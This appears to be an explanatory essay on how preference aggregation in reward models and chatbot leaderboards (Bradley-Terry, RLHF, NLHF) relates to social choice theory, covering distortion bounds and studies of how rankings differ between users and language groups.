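Leaderboards and reward models usually fit a single set of Bradley-Terry scores to everyone's votes, as if one person had cast them all. As with Zhao and colleagues' three strategies, if every pair is compared equally often, the fit ranks the options by Borda score, which here means the share of its comparisons that an option wins. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) includes a proof of this result, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) credits it to work from 2009 and 2024.

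The proof relies on the fact that the best-fitting scores make predicted wins equal actual wins. Let θi be option i's score, and count a comparison of an option with itself as half a win. Option i's predicted share of wins is then the average, over every option j, of

1/(1 + e^−(θi − θj)).

We average over the same list of options for every i, so an option's predicted share of wins depends only on its score θi and rises with it. Since the predicted and actual shares are equal, the scores put the options in the same order as the Borda scores. This holds even if the voters disagree so much that the Bradley-Terry model describes their votes badly.

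If voters are inconsistent, their votes contain some information about how much they care. Suppose each user picks X over Y with probability

1/(1 + e^−b(u(X) − u(Y))),

where b measures how sharp people's choices are. For the original three users, the pooled result depends on b.

| Sharpness b | First two users pick X | Third user picks X | X's overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 1% | 42% |
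| 20 | 88% | Almost 0% | 59% |

When b is 5, the slight preferences of the first two users produce only slightly lopsided votes, so Y wins, as it does when we add the utilities. When b is 20, a slight preference produces almost as many votes as a strong one, and X wins, as it does under majority rule.

We get a common unit by using the same b for everyone in the formula. If the third user had been less consistent and picked X 39 per cent of the time, with b at 5 we would have inferred a gap of 0.09 instead of 0.9, and X would have won with 54 per cent of the votes. Using the same b treats equally consistent choices as equally strong preferences, so the objection to counting just-noticeable steps applies here too.

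### How much utility the votes can lose

Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang use this formula in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and everyone has the same b. Like Zhao and colleagues, they measure the loss by distortion, but average utilities over users instead of prompts. If a method chose X for our three users, the best achievable average would be 1.9/1.2, or about 1.6, times the average under X. A method's distortion is the largest such ratio across all populations, even with unlimited votes.

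If each user supplies only one comparison, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) × (1 + e^−b)/(1 − e^−b)

when there are many possible responses. With b at 5, this is about 2.5.

To see how so much utility can disappear, suppose there are 100 responses to a prompt, one in Welsh and the rest in English. A fifth of the users read only Welsh, and they value the Welsh response at 1 and the English ones at 0. The other users can't read Welsh, so they value the Welsh response at 0 and each English one at 0.1. With b at 5, the Welsh readers pick the Welsh response over an English one 99 per cent of the time, and the other users pick it 38 per cent of the time. Overall, it wins 0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 = 50 per cent of its comparisons. Any two English responses also split the votes evenly.

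The exact figure is 50.07 per cent, but if Welsh readers make up 19.9 per cent of users, every pair is a tie. A method that uses only the votes then can't identify the Welsh response. It will almost certainly return an English response, with an average utility of 0.08, even though the Welsh response has an average utility of 0.2, which is 2.5 times as high.

If each user makes several comparisons, a method could in principle detect that the same people keep choosing the same response. But the lower bound still applies to any method that gives little or no probability to a response that loses to every other one. Standard preference training is one such method.

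### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Rémi Munos and colleagues published in 2024, uses the voters' comparisons directly instead of first fitting a reward to each response. It looks for a model that no rival would beat in more than half of the votes, where the rivals are all the models within a set distance of the starting model.

With no limit on distance, NLHF always returns the response that beats every other response, if there is one. If there is a cycle, it mixes responses. Suppose D beats E in 80 per cent of votes, E beats F in 60 per cent, and F beats D in 60 per cent. D has the highest Borda score, because it wins 60 per cent of its comparisons on average, so RLHF without a limit always returns D. A rival that always returned F would win 60 per cent of the votes against it. NLHF returns D and E 20 per cent of the time each and F 60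 per cent, and no rival can win more than half of the votes against that mixture. Social choice theorists call such a mixture a maximal lottery. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the idea to Germain Kreweras and the later work of Peter Fishburn.

Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF achieves the lowest distortion that their lower bound allows. NLHF's model must win at least half of the votes against every rival, including the model with the highest average utility. When b is 5, a model can win that many votes only if its average utility is at least 1/2.5, or 40%, of the rival's.

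| Method | Distortion with no limit on distance, b = 5 | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | About 2.5 | About 2.5 |
| RLHF or DPO | More than 2.5, at most about 6.4 | Can grow exponentially with b |

RLHF does worse with a limit on how far training can move the model from its starting point, because its rewards may come mainly from comparisons with responses that the trained model can hardly ever return. Suppose 97 per cent of users value response G at 0.2, H at 0 and K at 1, and the other 3 per cent value H at 1 and both G and K at 0. The developer has compared G and H almost entirely with K. But the starting model hardly ever returns K, and the limit prevents training from making K much more likely.

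When b is 5, H beats K 3.6 per cent of the time and G beats K 3.2 per cent. H therefore gets a slightly higher reward than G, and RLHF moves the model towards H. But G's average utility is 0.194, more than six times H's 0.03, and voters who compared the two directly would pick G 71 per cent of the time. NLHF compares only against rivals within the limit, so it would mostly choose G.

A distortion of 2.5 means that NLHF delivers at least 40 per cent of the achievable average utility in every population that fits the assumptions. In most populations it may deliver far more, so the figure doesn't mean that trained models lose 60 per cent of the utility their users could have had. The bounds also don't prove that NLHF beats RLHF on any actual set of users. The example with G, H and K needs comparisons that differ greatly from what the starting model writes, and Gölz and colleagues leave open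 how badly RLHF can do when the two match. The lower bound does mean that collecting more single comparisons from anonymous users can't remove the possible loss, because the votes in the Welsh example are the same however many there are.

The ratio also concerns only the average over all users. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that NLHF's guarantee doesn't extend to particular groups. A model could reach 40 per cent of the achievable average across the whole population while giving Welsh readers nothing.

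### How far users differ from the pooled ranking

Pooled votes can conceal a large group that dislikes all the top models. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary populations who rank six models, *a* to *f*. In the first, 60 per cent rank them in alphabetical order and 40 per cent in reverse. The second has ten equal groups with different rankings, and everyone's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*. In both populations, each model beats every later one in the alphabet by 60 to 40, so the Bradley-Terry ranking is the same and its top three are *a*, *b* and *c*. These include everyone's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three models that 40 per cent of people like least.

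They propose a condition called local stability to protect such groups. A leaderboard's top k models violate it if more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. The first population's top three violate it, because 40 per cent of users prefer *f* to all three, and the limit is a third. The condition needs only each person's order and a count of people, so it avoids comparing utilities. But checking it requires several comparisons from the same user, and a pooled list of votes doesn't group them by user. In experiments based partly on data from LMArena, the Bradley-Terry ranking sometimes violated the condition.

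To measure how much real users differ, *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users. It compared each user's ranking with the pooled one using a rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship. With Bradley-Terry scores, the correlation averaged 0.04 and was below 0.1 for 66 users. With Elo ratings, which start equal and change a little after each vote, it averaged 0.43.

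Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the pooled ranking misleads most users. That is too strong, because both averages come from the same votes by the same people, so a difference in taste can't explain why one is ten times the other. The users sent an average of 59 prompts each, and some sent only 25, to a pool of 20 models. With 59 comparisons, each model appears about six times. A model that a user would pick 60 per cent of the time still has a 32 per cent chance of losing at least three out of five comparisons. Even users with identical preferences would get quite different rankings from so few votes, and Bradley-Terry scores can become extreme when a model wins or loses all of its few comparisons.

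A further test gives some evidence of real differences between users. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted users' scores for the models from the topics and style of their prompts. Compared with giving everyone the average scores, this reduced the error by 35 per cent for Elo ratings and 12 per cent for Bradley-Terry scores. But they tested the predictions on only 18 users and used the results from those same users to choose the predictor's design, so the reported improvement is probably too large.

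Language groups provide more votes than individuals do. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) studied about 89,000 Arena comparisons of 52 models in 116 languages. The top five models in the pooled ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average in rankings for separate language families. Grok-4, one of those five, came last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Rankings by language also separated the models much more clearly than rankings from random groups of votes, which suggests that the differences aren't all chance. But some groups had as few as 50 votes, about one per model, so their rankings are very rough.

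Moondra and colleagues also report that between two thirds and 72 per cent of decisive votes are cancelled by an opposite vote on the same pair of models. This is weaker evidence of disagreement. If a pair splits 64 to 36, then 72 of the 100 votes cancel, but a single inconsistent voter could produce the same split. The data don't identify voters, so we can't tell how much of the cancelling comes from disagreement between people and how much from people who would vote differently if asked again.
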